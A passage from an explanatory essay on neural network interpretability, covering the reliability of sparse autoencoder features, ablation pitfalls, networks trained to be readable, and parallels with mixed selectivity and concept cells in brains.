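Sparse autoencoders present researchers with a further problem because they are themselves trained networks. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its best match in the other autoencoder had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both the direction that detects the feature and the direction that rebuilds it, which allows matched directions to differ by up to about 45°.

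Even so, the two autoencoders shared only 42% of their features in Pythia 160M and 30% in Llama 3 8B. Across nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Some of these had good descriptions. For example, one detected abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the feature matched to it in another autoencoder detected fragments of longer words. Training the autoencoders for longer increased the overlap, and giving them more features reduced it. An older type of autoencoder, which penalises the sum of the activations, was more consistent.

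Two autoencoders can fail this test and still have found the same thing. Suppose one has three features along the axes of a three-dimensional space, and the other has

(2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3)

These three directions are at right angles to each other and span the same space, but none has a cosine above 0.67 with any axis, so the autoencoders share no features by the 0.7 standard.

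Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence that this happens in practice. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. Features reappeared about 75% of the time on average, but most did so either nearly always or almost never. The individual unstable features changed from one autoencoder to the next, but together they occupied much the same part of activation space each time. They also mattered less to the model's predictions. Removing them had little effect, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to compensate for the unstable ones being active less often. The results of Paulo and Belrose are therefore less worrying for someone who wants to know what a layer represents, but the problem remains for anyone who wants to label each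 feature.

An autoencoder can also consistently learn a misleading set of features. Chanin and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, call one such error absorption. Suppose a model represents the word "short" by adding two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "starts with S" and one for "short". An autoencoder with a feature for each direction needs an activation of 1 for each, for a total of 2. If its "short" feature instead points halfway between the two directions, that feature alone can reproduce the sum with an activation of 1.41. The penalty on activations favours this second solution, in which the "starts with S" feature does not activate on "short". Chanin and colleagues found this in Gemma 2 2B, where a feature for words starting with S did not respond to "short".

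### Convincing patterns in random directions and untrained networks

Bolukbasi and colleagues' comparison of neurons with random directions, mentioned earlier, is a reason to be wary of a clear pattern in the inputs that most strongly activate a neuron. They studied BERT, an early language model from Google. According to Shi and colleagues, human annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sentence sets for neurons and 82% of those for random directions, but in only 14% of random sets of sentences.

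The low figure for random sentences suggests that the annotators weren't just imagining patterns. They more likely found patterns because BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to have something in common. The patterns also depended on the source of the sentences. The annotators confidently gave one neuron three incompatible descriptions when they saw sentences from three different collections. A description should therefore at least fit text from another source.

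Automatic scores have the same weakness. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They scored 100 features from each autoencoder by how well a language model could tell from a description which words activated the feature, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Features from the random models scored nearly as high as those from the trained ones. In a control that gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, features scored about 0.5, compared with 0.63 to 0.99 for a sample from the largest trained model.

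This result arises partly because a network with random weights still tends to respond to the same word in a similar way each time, so an autoencoder can find features for single words such as "small" or "tasks", which are easy to describe. In the trained models, but not the random ones, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words. The score does not capture this difference because it measures how easy a feature is to describe.

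In January 2026, Heap and colleagues revised and retitled the paper. The revision limits the claim to "many settings" and is more explicit about the study's limitations. It adds results from five random seeds for the smallest model and from autoencoders trained on a billion tokens instead of 100 million. These autoencoders behaved much like the originals.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model and randomised the autoencoder instead. They fixed parts of it at random values, or allowed its directions to move only a limited distance from their random starting points. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for making targeted changes to the model's behaviour. Fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90 and 0.72 on the same measures.

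Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on synthetic data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, four autoencoder designs each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. So an autoencoder can reproduce activations fairly well with mostly the wrong features.

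However, autoencoders do learn something from trained models, as a test with known answers can show. Karvonen and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues also review, trained a model on chess moves and tried to reconstruct the board from an autoencoder's features. The reconstructions scored 0.85 with the trained model and 0.01 with an untrained one. Probes trained directly on the positions of the pieces scored 0.98, so the model represented more about the board than the autoencoder's features captured.

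### When removing a part gives the wrong answer

Ablation tests what a part does by removing it, but it can still mislead because other parts can compensate for the loss. For example, a network might output A + B, where B = max(0, 2 − A). If A is normally 3, B is 0 and the output is 3. Removing A reduces the output only to 2, because B rises to 2. Removing B alone changes nothing. A researcher who removed one part at a time would conclude that A contributes 1 and B contributes 0, although removing both reduces the output by 3.

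Wang and colleagues found backup attention heads that take over when the main heads fail. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described a similar effect between layers, in which later layers compensate for an earlier one that the researchers have removed. They called it the Hydra effect. A backup may do nothing until something else is missing, unlike two circuits that both operate all the time.

If parts back each other up, changing them together should have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, as in the example (3 compared with 1 + 0). Yavuz partly tested this in experiments with 12 neurons. The combined effects were usually about 20% smaller than the sum, so there was no general sign of backups within the groups. But Yavuz chose neurons with large measured or estimated effects of their own, which may have excluded backups, because a backup has little effect until the main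 part is gone. Neurons outside the group being changed could also have compensated.

Ablation can also overstate a part's role. In another experiment, Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B ten multiple-choice questions about capital cities and set 12 neurons to zero. This reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect. A typical activation was about 2.5 in size and varied by only about 0.12 between questions. The model relied on the neurons having roughly their usual values, but there was no evidence that they helped it distinguish one capital from another.

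### The part that the features leave out

A list of neurons accounts for all of a layer's activations, even if some of the neurons have poor labels. The features of a sparse autoencoder do not. They only approximate the activations, and researchers call what is left over "dark matter". In a study that Shi and colleagues review, Engels and colleagues measured this remainder in Gemma 2 9B for autoencoders of different sizes and fitted the formula

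unexplained share of the variance = 0.186 + 2.708 × (number of features)^−0.317

This gives 31% for 16,000 features and 22% for a million. By this formula, no number of features would reduce it below 18.6%. But that limit is an extrapolation and applies to one method, so a different kind of decomposition might do better.

The remainder isn't just noise, since Engels and colleagues could partly predict it from the original activations, and larger autoencoders tended to do poorly on the same passages as smaller ones. It may include information that the layer represents on most inputs, which a method that favours sparsity would tend to leave out. It may also include rare features, because omitting them adds little to the average error.

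The share of variance a method captures doesn't show how much the remainder matters to the model. Gurnee and colleagues split the activations for a concept into a part the J-lens could capture, which held a median of 6–7% of the variance, and the rest. Swapping the small part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest did so in 5%. A large remainder could therefore be unimportant for a particular task, or a small one could be crucial.

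In circuits built from features, the part of the model's activity that the features don't explain seems to matter. Marks and colleagues found that removing this part from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic traced the paths from input to output in an 18-layer model, using 10 million features in place of the model's neurons. Weighted by strength, 39% of the paths passed through the unexplained part. When Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, they judged that it gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

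### How hard is it to find the smallest circuit?

Even if researchers agreed on what a circuit must do, they might not be able to find the smallest one that does it. Each candidate is quick to check on a fixed set of inputs, but there may be far too many candidates. Yavuz could test every subset of 12 neurons because there are only 4,096, but 100 neurons have about 10³⁰ subsets.

In 2024, Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved that for many versions of this problem, no method can be efficient on every network, even if it avoids checking every candidate. This holds even among simple networks without attention. The proofs assume that P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, which means that some problems have no efficient method of solution even though their solutions are easy to check. Such proofs usually translate a known hard puzzle into a network, so that a quick way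 to find the smallest circuit would also be a quick way to solve the puzzle.

This rules out a fast method guaranteed to find the smallest circuit in every network, and neither better tools nor more capable AI researchers could get around it. But it is a worst-case result, which shows that some networks are hard to search but not whether trained networks are among them. Finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities is also hard in the worst case, yet mathematicians have found the shortest tour of a set of 85,900 points. Trained networks might or might not have regularities that make the search easier.

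Some searches are easy because the circuit being sought is small. 144 attention heads form only 10,296 pairs, so He and colleagues could check them all. For larger circuits, researchers use shortcuts. Arora and colleagues, for example, ranked neurons by influence to find their 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement. A much smaller circuit might exist, but that would not make theirs wrong, because they did not claim it was the smallest. Adolfi and colleagues also proved that some less demanding questions about circuits can be answered efficiently.

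## Removing a suspected cause: networks trained to be readable

Developers trained most of the networks discussed so far for performance alone, and researchers tried to read them afterward. Researchers can also change a network's design or training to make it easier to read, which tests a suspected cause of opacity. If the cause is real, removing it should make the network more readable, and any loss of performance shows how much the opacity helped. The results need careful interpretation, because a change may affect several things at once and a measure of readability can be wrong.

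### An activation function that discourages sharing

An early experiment of this kind came from Anthropic. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the function that the neurons of a language model apply to their sums. In the new function, called SoLU, a neuron's activation depends on the other neurons in the layer:

SoLU(xᵢ) = xᵢ × e^xᵢ ÷ (the sum of e^xⱼ over all neurons j)

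Large sums suppress small ones, which penalises features spread over many neurons. In a layer of four neurons, a feature stored on one neuron as (4, 0, 0, 0) keeps an activation of about 3.8. The same feature spread as (2, 2, 2, 2) has the same length, but SoLU reduces it to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), a quarter of that length.

With SoLU alone, neurons seemed much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller. The researchers then added a LayerNorm, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard overall size, and the loss of performance disappeared. In models with up to 50 billion parameters, the difference in performance was equivalent to changing the model's size by at most 5%.

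To measure readability, three of the researchers looked at text that strongly activated each neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and marked it interpretable if one idea explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. The share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to 60% in models with up to 40 layers. In the 64-layer model it rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of about five neurons in a sample of 60, which could easily be due to chance.

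The LayerNorm had probably let the spread-out features back in. Multiplying every activation by the same number doesn't change its output, so it can enlarge a pattern that SoLU has shrunk. In an informal check that was not blind, one researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". Unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it, mainly among weak activations. Elhage and colleagues concluded that SoLU made some features easier to see and others harder. They later lost confidence in their measure because it covered only strong activations.

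They took the results as circumstantial evidence for superposition, because performance fell when SoLU suppressed spread-out features and recovered when those features could return. But they had originally added the LayerNorm to improve training, and better training could explain part of the recovery.

### Can a readable network perform as well?

SoLU's hidden features illustrate a general objection to readable designs. If a readable network performs as well as an ordinary one, it must have the information that this performance requires, so any of it that is missing from the readable parts must be elsewhere in the network. A reader's comment on *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a forum summary of the paper, adds that researchers who keep whichever designs look readable and perform well might end up selecting networks that do their important computation in parts that the tools don't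 cover.

The objection is a good reason to check everywhere information could go, but it doesn't prove that a readable network must contain unreadable information somewhere. Two networks can perform equally well on average without having learned the same things. For example, the SoLU models seemed slightly better at arithmetic and slightly worse at trivia than the ordinary ones. More importantly, the same information can take a more or less readable form, as with the rotated features described earlier.

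### Forcing most weights to zero

In a more drastic OpenAI experiment, published in November 2025 as *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero. They gradually lowered the number of weights kept, usually over the first half of training, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations at each point in the network to be nonzero.

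Each neuron in these models has a few dozen connections, compared with thousands in an ordinary network, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025). Spreading a concept over many neurons therefore uses up connections that the network needs for other things. Sparse weights also prevent most interference between features. Leo Gao's post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* gives this as the method's main advantage, since features can't interact through connections that don't exist.

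To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model has to choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they fixed as many units as possible at their average activations while keeping the loss at 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The remaining units formed a circuit, whose size was the number of nonzero weights connecting them. At any given task loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with a similar training loss.

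One circuit, with only nine connections, selects a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron's value is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

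A second circuit measures how deeply lists are nested, which determines whether the model outputs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the preceding text. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but the same two in 100 tokens give 0.02. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would close too few brackets in long lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is a strong result because nobody had used this failure to find the circuit.

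However, the researchers needed about a day of work to explain each of the three circuits by hand, and they had chosen the tasks for these circuits because they looked simple. In circuits for more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several units that also did other things, though less than in ordinary models. Some units also carried information in the strength of their activations, so a label that describes only when a unit is active would be incomplete.

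### What the zeros cost

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

The extra computation reflects the limits of the hardware and the training method as well as the advantage of opacity. Graphics chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks, but only about 60 trillion on anything else. The researchers' training method could not take full advantage of the zeros, so it spent much of the computation multiplying by them. It also left many neurons permanently inactive. Better software could reduce the waste, but Gao and colleagues think that sparse networks will never be as efficient as dense ones, even on specially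 designed chips, because each weight needs its own route from memory.

When the researchers removed more weights at a fixed total model size, circuits became smaller but the model became less capable, as measured by its higher loss. Making the model wider with the same number of nonzero weights also made circuits smaller, but lowered the loss.

Part of the reason may be that the position of each nonzero weight also holds information. Specifying which million of a billion weights are nonzero takes about 11 million bits, or 11 bits per nonzero weight. This suggests one answer to the objection that the information must be hidden somewhere. A sparse network can store some of it in its pattern of connections, which people can draw as a diagram.

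### Did the search create the circuits?

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, although on one of three tasks only two sparse models had smaller circuits than the ordinary model. But the search could also find circuits for things the model did not do. Drori invented a nonsense rule that required "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 units that followed this rule more than 95% of the time. A circuit for choosing "he" or "she", which the model had learned to do, needed about 10 units.

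Removing units can create behaviour as well as isolate it. Suppose one unit raises the score of "when" by 3 after a woman's name, and another lowers it by 3. Their effects cancel in the full model, but a search that removes the second unit leaves a working circuit for the nonsense rule. LayerNorm worsens this by amplifying whatever remains. When Drori prevented this amplification, the circuits became much larger.

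Some of the circuits also generalised differently from the model. In sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", the right pronoun refers to the first person named. Drori ran the search only on sentences with one man and one woman, where choosing the pronoun for the opposite gender to the second person named also works. Many of the resulting circuits used that shortcut and failed when both people had the same gender, although the full model got 81% of those cases right.

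Drori's criticism applies to the search for circuits, not to sparse training. Drori also set removed units to zero instead of their averages, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. Gao and colleagues tested their prediction about brackets on the complete model, so that result is more certain than the 16-fold difference in circuit size. The same search produced the circuits for both kinds of model, but it might distort one kind more than the other.

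*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) avoids some of these problems by trying to explain weights one at a time. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models passed its tests, far more than in ordinary models. As *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* points out, a unit can do different jobs on different inputs, so it is important to test explanations on the full range of training text, not just one task.

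Sparse weights alone may not make a network easier to interpret, however. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from trained image networks, then trained the networks further to recover some of the lost accuracy. The remaining connections divided more cleanly into groups, but the circuits for recognising each class did not shrink. They took up about 15% of the units in the original network and slightly more in the sparser ones. Zhang compared circuits that matched their own models equally well, and limited LayerNorm's amplification, which would otherwise have made circuits in the sparsest networks look smaller than they were.

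One explanation is that a network finds a simpler method only if the restriction applies during training, and that removing weights afterwards leaves the old method in place. But Zhang's networks also kept at least 100 times the share of weights that the sparsest OpenAI models did, and they processed images instead of code. A direct test would use two copies of a network and remove the same share of weights from each, during training in one and after training in the other.

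### The same weights, more neurons

Another experiment keeps the number of nonzero weights fixed and changes only how many neurons share them. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, used a task in which the network has to detect whether all the variables in at least one group of four are on. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 from each of eight variables and a bias of −3, followed by a ReLU. It responds to a complete group, but it also responds to two variables from each of two groups. Two neurons that divide the eight weights between them don't make this mistake:

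| Variables on | One neuron for variables 1–8 | Neuron for 1–4 | Neuron for 5–8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 5, 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Kong and colleagues trained a network with eight neurons on eight groups, split each neuron in two, and continued training. They removed the smallest weights to make up for the extra output connections. The original network, with the same amount of training, reached 78.7% accuracy. Splitting the neurons according to the groups raised this to 99.4%, and splitting them at random raised it to 88.7%.

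Random splits help because two groups collide only if all eight of their variables connect to the same neuron. The researchers estimate that doubling the number of neurons reduces the expected number of such collisions to about 1/128 of its previous value. Their measures of feature overlap fell as accuracy rose. A control network with the same number of neurons and weights, but without the strict division of inputs, generally did worse, so the number of neurons alone does not explain the improvement.

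The method also improved image classifiers, although splits based on estimated features were no better there than random ones. The gains shrank as the networks became wider. This fits the finding in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) that adding neurons lowered the loss of toy networks until they had more neurons than features. Kong and colleagues did not test transformers, and on images they measured how similar the neurons' weights were, not whether a person could interpret the neurons.

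Splitting neurons can also make a trained network more readable. *DUNE* (2026) replaces a polysemantic neuron with one neuron for each concept it responds to, and divides the original weights among them in a way meant to preserve the network's behaviour. The result depends on first identifying the right concepts, which is the main difficulty in a large model.

### Do mixtures of experts have less superposition?

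Elhage and colleagues predicted in their paper on toy models that mixture-of-experts models would have less superposition than ordinary ones. These models contain many more neurons than they use on any one token, which can give features more room without adding computation per token. Features in different experts also can't interfere if the router never selects those experts together.

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) tested this in toy networks that had to compress and reconstruct 100 features. An ordinary network had 20 hidden dimensions, and the others divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. With more experts, each dimension held fewer features. The ordinary network had a consistently lower loss, and the gap nearly closed only when there were many experts, although the paper's abstract suggests that holding fewer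 features per dimension need not reduce performance. Because the total number of dimensions was fixed, the experiment also left out the extra neurons that are one of the main advantages of real mixtures of experts.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) searched 12 real language models for the single neurons that best detected each of 58 concepts, including parts of speech and features of computer code. Neurons in experts did better than those in ordinary models, particularly when the router used a small share of the experts. Mixtral, which uses a quarter of its experts on each token, did worse than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%. Extra size did not explain the advantage, since a mixture of experts that uses about a billion parameters per token beat an ordinary model from the same family that uses seven billion.

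This supports the prediction, but the comparison favours mixtures of experts in two ways. A model with many experts offers more chances to find one good neuron. Each expert's neurons also had to classify only the tokens the router sent to that expert, and this sorting can itself make neurons look selective.

The test also doesn't measure superposition directly. A neuron that responds to every closing bracket and every cooking ingredient could score well as a bracket detector if few of the test tokens were ingredients. Researchers would also need to check what else activates each neuron and how much the directions of different features overlap within an expert.

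### Is opacity the price of efficiency?

Networks may be opaque because opacity is efficient. SoLU without the LayerNorm and the sparse transformers support this, since both became more readable but much less efficient. Opacity may also result partly from design choices that developers could change. Kong and colleagues' split neurons support this, as does the retrained InceptionV1, which became far more readable at the same size.

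The two readings conflict less if we distinguish a limit on neurons from a limit on weights. A layer with 1,000 neurons and 1,000 weights per neuron has a million weights, and so does a layer with 10,000 neurons and 100 weights per neuron. If the number of weights limits how much a network can compute, as the theory of capacity suggests, both layers might be able to compute 5,000 features. The first would have to share neurons between features, while the second could give each feature its own neuron. But the second layer runs much less efficiently on today's chips. Some opacity may therefore result from using hardware that favours dense networks, and not from intelligence as such. Mixtures of experts are a partial exception, because developers adopted them for efficiency and they may also be more readable.

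These experiments mostly address how networks share neurons and connections, but they can't provide a short description of a task that has none. Gao and colleagues accept that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description, and they expect even a successful version of their method to produce enormous circuits for complex behaviour.

It is also unclear whether making models readable reduces their performance more or less as they grow. SoLU without the LayerNorm hurt the performance of large models more than small ones, but making sparse transformers wider improved both their ability and their readability. The sparse transformers were far smaller than leading models, so that improvement may not continue at larger sizes.

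## Brains are hard to read for similar reasons, and for different ones

Neuroscientists had found neurons that respond to odd mixtures of things before anyone trained a large network. They have several explanations for these neurons, some of which closely match the causes of opacity in networks and some of which are only superficially similar.

### Neurons that respond to combinations

Many of the relevant experiments study the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps an animal follow rules and keep things in mind. Electrodes record the spikes (brief electrical pulses) of single neurons while a monkey performs a task. Many of these neurons respond to a combination of task variables, such as a particular picture under a particular rule, a property neuroscientists call mixed selectivity.

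In 2013 Mattia Rigotti and colleagues showed why it might be useful for single neurons to respond to combinations of task features. They analysed recordings from monkeys that saw two of four pictures in a row and had to remember both over a short delay. In one version of the task, the monkey then had to look at the same two pictures in the right order. In the other, the monkey saw a second sequence and reported whether the two sequences matched. With 12 possible sequences and two versions, there were 24 conditions.

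The advantage of mixing is easier to see with four conditions. Suppose the rule and the picture can each be 0 or 1, and the monkey should press a button when exactly one of them is 1. This is exclusive-or (XOR) again. A readout neuron adds up its weighted inputs and fires if the total is above a threshold θ. If its only inputs are a neuron for the rule, with weight u, and a neuron for the picture, with weight v, it needs

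u > θ, v > θ, u + v ≤ θ and 0 ≤ θ

The first two conditions make u + v greater than 2θ, which is at least θ because θ is not negative. That contradicts the third condition, so no weights work. A neuron that responds to a linear mixture, such as 0.6 × rule + 0.4 × picture, doesn't help, because a weighted sum that includes it is still just a weighted sum of the rule and the picture. But a third neuron that is active only when both are 1 is a nonlinear mixture, and it solves the problem:

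| Rule | Picture | "Both" neuron | Rule + picture − 2 × both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Artificial networks use their hidden layers in a similar way, as *Inter-synaptic learning of combination rules in a cortical network model* (2014) points out.

There are 16 ways to divide four conditions into "fire" and "don't fire". A readout of the two pure neurons can produce 14 of them, and adding the third neuron makes all 16 possible. The pure neurons place the conditions at the corners of a square, and the third neuron lifts one corner out of the plane. A simple readout can make more divisions when the conditions span more dimensions.

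Rigotti and colleagues used this relationship to estimate the dimension of prefrontal activity from the number of divisions a linear readout could make. If each neuron had responded only to the first picture, the second picture, the version of the task, or a linear mixture of these, the 24 conditions could have spanned at most 8 dimensions. The estimate was close to the maximum of 24. The estimated dimension fell on trials when the monkeys made mistakes, even though the researchers could still decode which pictures the monkeys had seen. This links nonlinear mixing to performance, although a lapse of attention might have caused both the mistakes and the lower dimension.

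Mixing that helps a readout neuron can mislead a researcher who studies neurons one at a time. Suppose the rule and the picture are each coded as 0 or 1, and an XOR neuron is active when exactly one of them is 1. Its average activity is the same under both rules, so it seems to carry no information about the rule. But if another neuron shows that the picture is 1, activity in the XOR neuron means that the rule is 0. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) conclude that people can interpret a mixed neuron only in the context of other neurons.

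### When mixing makes things harder to recover

When an animal sees several objects at once, each neuron's response can be a mixture of its responses to the separate objects. In 2015, Emin Orhan and Wei Ji Ma showed that some common forms of this mixing make the objects much harder to recover from the neurons' responses, often more so than a large increase in noise would.

Suppose one neuron's response is 0.6a + 0.4b and another's is 0.4a + 0.6b, where a and b are the strengths of two objects. The difference between the responses is only 0.2(a − b), so a readout has to multiply it by 5 to find a − b, which also multiplies the noise by 5. If both neurons take a plain average, no readout can separate the objects. Orhan and Ma found that mixing does less harm when neurons mix the objects in different proportions.

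Neurons may avoid some of this problem by responding to different stimuli at different times. *Neurons in Primate Visual Cortex Alternate between Responses to Multiple Stimuli* (2016) reports evidence that most cells in a motion area of the monkey's brain respond mainly to one of two stimuli at a time. If a cell fires 40 spikes per second for one stimulus and 10 for the other, and responds to each half the time, its average is 25. A researcher who saw only the average would wrongly conclude that the cell responds to a mixture of the two.

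Johnston (2020), on the other hand, found that nonlinear mixing makes a code much more reliable for the same number of spikes. For example, four neurons can encode two features with two values each. In a pure code, each neuron stands for one value of one feature, so every stimulus activates two neurons. In a mixed code, each neuron stands for one combination of values, so every stimulus activates one. If a stimulus produces ten spikes on average, each active neuron fires about five times in the pure code and ten times in the mixed one. If spikes occur at random and the other neurons stay silent, the chance that an active neuron fails to fire at all is 0.7% in the pure code and 0.005% in the mixed one.

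These results are compatible because the mixing in Orhan and Ma's problem moves different stimuli closer together in activation space, while the mixing in Johnston's moves them further apart. But the second kind of mixing needs many neurons. With ten features instead of two, the pure code would need 20 neurons and the mixed code would need 1,024.

### How much mixing is there?

Later recordings show more variation than Rigotti and colleagues' estimate suggests. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* (2022) found only limited nonlinear mixing in both areas, with more in the prefrontal cortex. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* (2024) reports on monkeys trained to judge whether two numbers were the same. Some prefrontal neurons responded to only one of number, order or the decision,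 while others responded to combinations of them.

Such counts depend on which variables the experimenters choose. *Persistent Activity During Working Memory From Front to Back* (2021) raises the possibility that apparently mixed neurons encode variables nobody has identified yet. Cammarata makes a similar claim about the cat-and-car neuron, which looked mixed until somebody thought of the V shape.

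Random connections are also enough to produce mixing, so it needs no special explanation. In *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* (2016), 99.9% of the units in a model with random internal connections had mixed selectivity. But in *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity seen in PFC*, Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2014) found that random models explained only part of the mixing in the monkeys' data. Adding a form of learning based on which neurons are active together brought the models closer to the data.

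### Mixed selectivity is not superposition

It is tempting to treat mixed selectivity as the neuroscientist's name for superposition, but the two terms describe different things:

| | Mixed selectivity | Superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Defined by | what a neuron responds to | overlap between feature directions |
| Number of dimensions | can exceed the number of task variables | smaller than the number of features |
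| Effect on a readout | nonlinear mixing allows more divisions | interference between features |
| Need for sparse features | none | strong |

In the XOR example, the population has three neurons for two variables. If we count "both" as a third feature, the three features lie at right angles in three dimensions, so they don't interfere. The third neuron is therefore mixed without superposition. Linear mixing can also occur without superposition, as with the rotated features described earlier. But a neuron in superposition does count as mixed if it responds to two of the variables that an experimenter happens to vary.

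The experiments above could not have detected superposition. A task with 24 conditions can reveal at most 24 dimensions, while a monkey's prefrontal cortex has many millions of neurons. Demonstrating superposition there would require recovering more features than there are dimensions, as it does in the middle layers of language models.

### Brains also contain selective neurons

Some brain neurons are much easier to describe. According to the efficient coding hypothesis, which Horace Barlow set out in 1961, sensory neurons have adapted to the regularities of the natural world so that they don't waste spikes on what is predictable. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field tested a version of this idea called sparse coding. Their program learned to rebuild small patches of nature photographs as weighted sums of patterns from a learned list, while minimising

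squared error of the rebuilt patch + λ × a penalty on the weights of the patterns

where λ sets how strongly the program favours using few patterns. The program started with random patterns and ended up with short, tilted edges at particular positions. These closely resemble the stimuli that best activate many neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex.

Sparse autoencoders apply the idea of sparse coding to a network's activations. Shi and colleagues point out that sparse coding and the theory of superposition share a central question, which is when one can recover a sparse list from fewer measurements than it has entries. But in Olshausen and Field's model, each pattern on the list corresponds to a neuron, while a direction on a sparse autoencoder's list often matches no single neuron.

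The model also simplifies V1. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2019), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, note that relatively few visual neurons have such clearly defined preferences, and that neurons with ambiguous preferences often carry a lot of information about the task.

The most selective neurons known in people are concept cells. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded from the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, in epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted in their brains for treatment. One unit responded to very different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston but not to photographs of other people. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and her written name. Of 993 recorded units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of these responded to one person,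 place or thing across different pictures.

A neuron that responds to only one person in a test may still respond to many other things. Suppose each neuron responds to 100 of the 20,000 things a patient can recognise, and researchers show the patient 100 of the 20,000, chosen at random. About 61% of the neurons would respond to nothing in the test, and 77% of the rest would respond to exactly one thing and so look selective. Quiroga and colleagues' results show that a neuron can respond to a concept in many forms, but a test with so few concepts can't rule out that it also responds to dozens of others.

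Selective neurons are not necessarily the important ones, either. Barrett and colleagues describe an experiment that switched off single neurons in image networks. How selective a neuron was for one class of images had little relation to how much overall accuracy fell without it. Selectivity was only weakly correlated (about 0.22) with the drop in accuracy on the worst-affected class. Such experiments are difficult in a brain, so nobody knows how well this result applies to concept cells.

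### Letting the neurons' responses choose the pictures

A label such as "face neuron" also depends on which pictures researchers think of showing. Binxu Wang, quoted in Harvard's *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons ‘want’*, says that calling a neuron a "cat neuron" can be useful but "can also be a trap".

In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds across the visual hierarchy*, Wang and Ponce (2026) therefore used the neurons' responses to choose the pictures. They showed monkeys computer-generated images and recorded how strongly a neuron fired for each. A search program then adjusted the image generator's settings to raise the firing rate, and the process repeated for dozens of rounds. They ran this with two generators at once, one that produces textures and one that produces realistic objects.

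For one recording site in the inferotemporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects, the texture generator produced a brown curved surface and the object generator produced a bird-like creature on grass. Both images raised the site's activity by about the same amount, and both contained a similar curved edge, which formed the bird's neck in the second image. Someone who had seen only the second image might have concluded that the site responds to birds.

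The number of searches that raised a site's activity varied by area:

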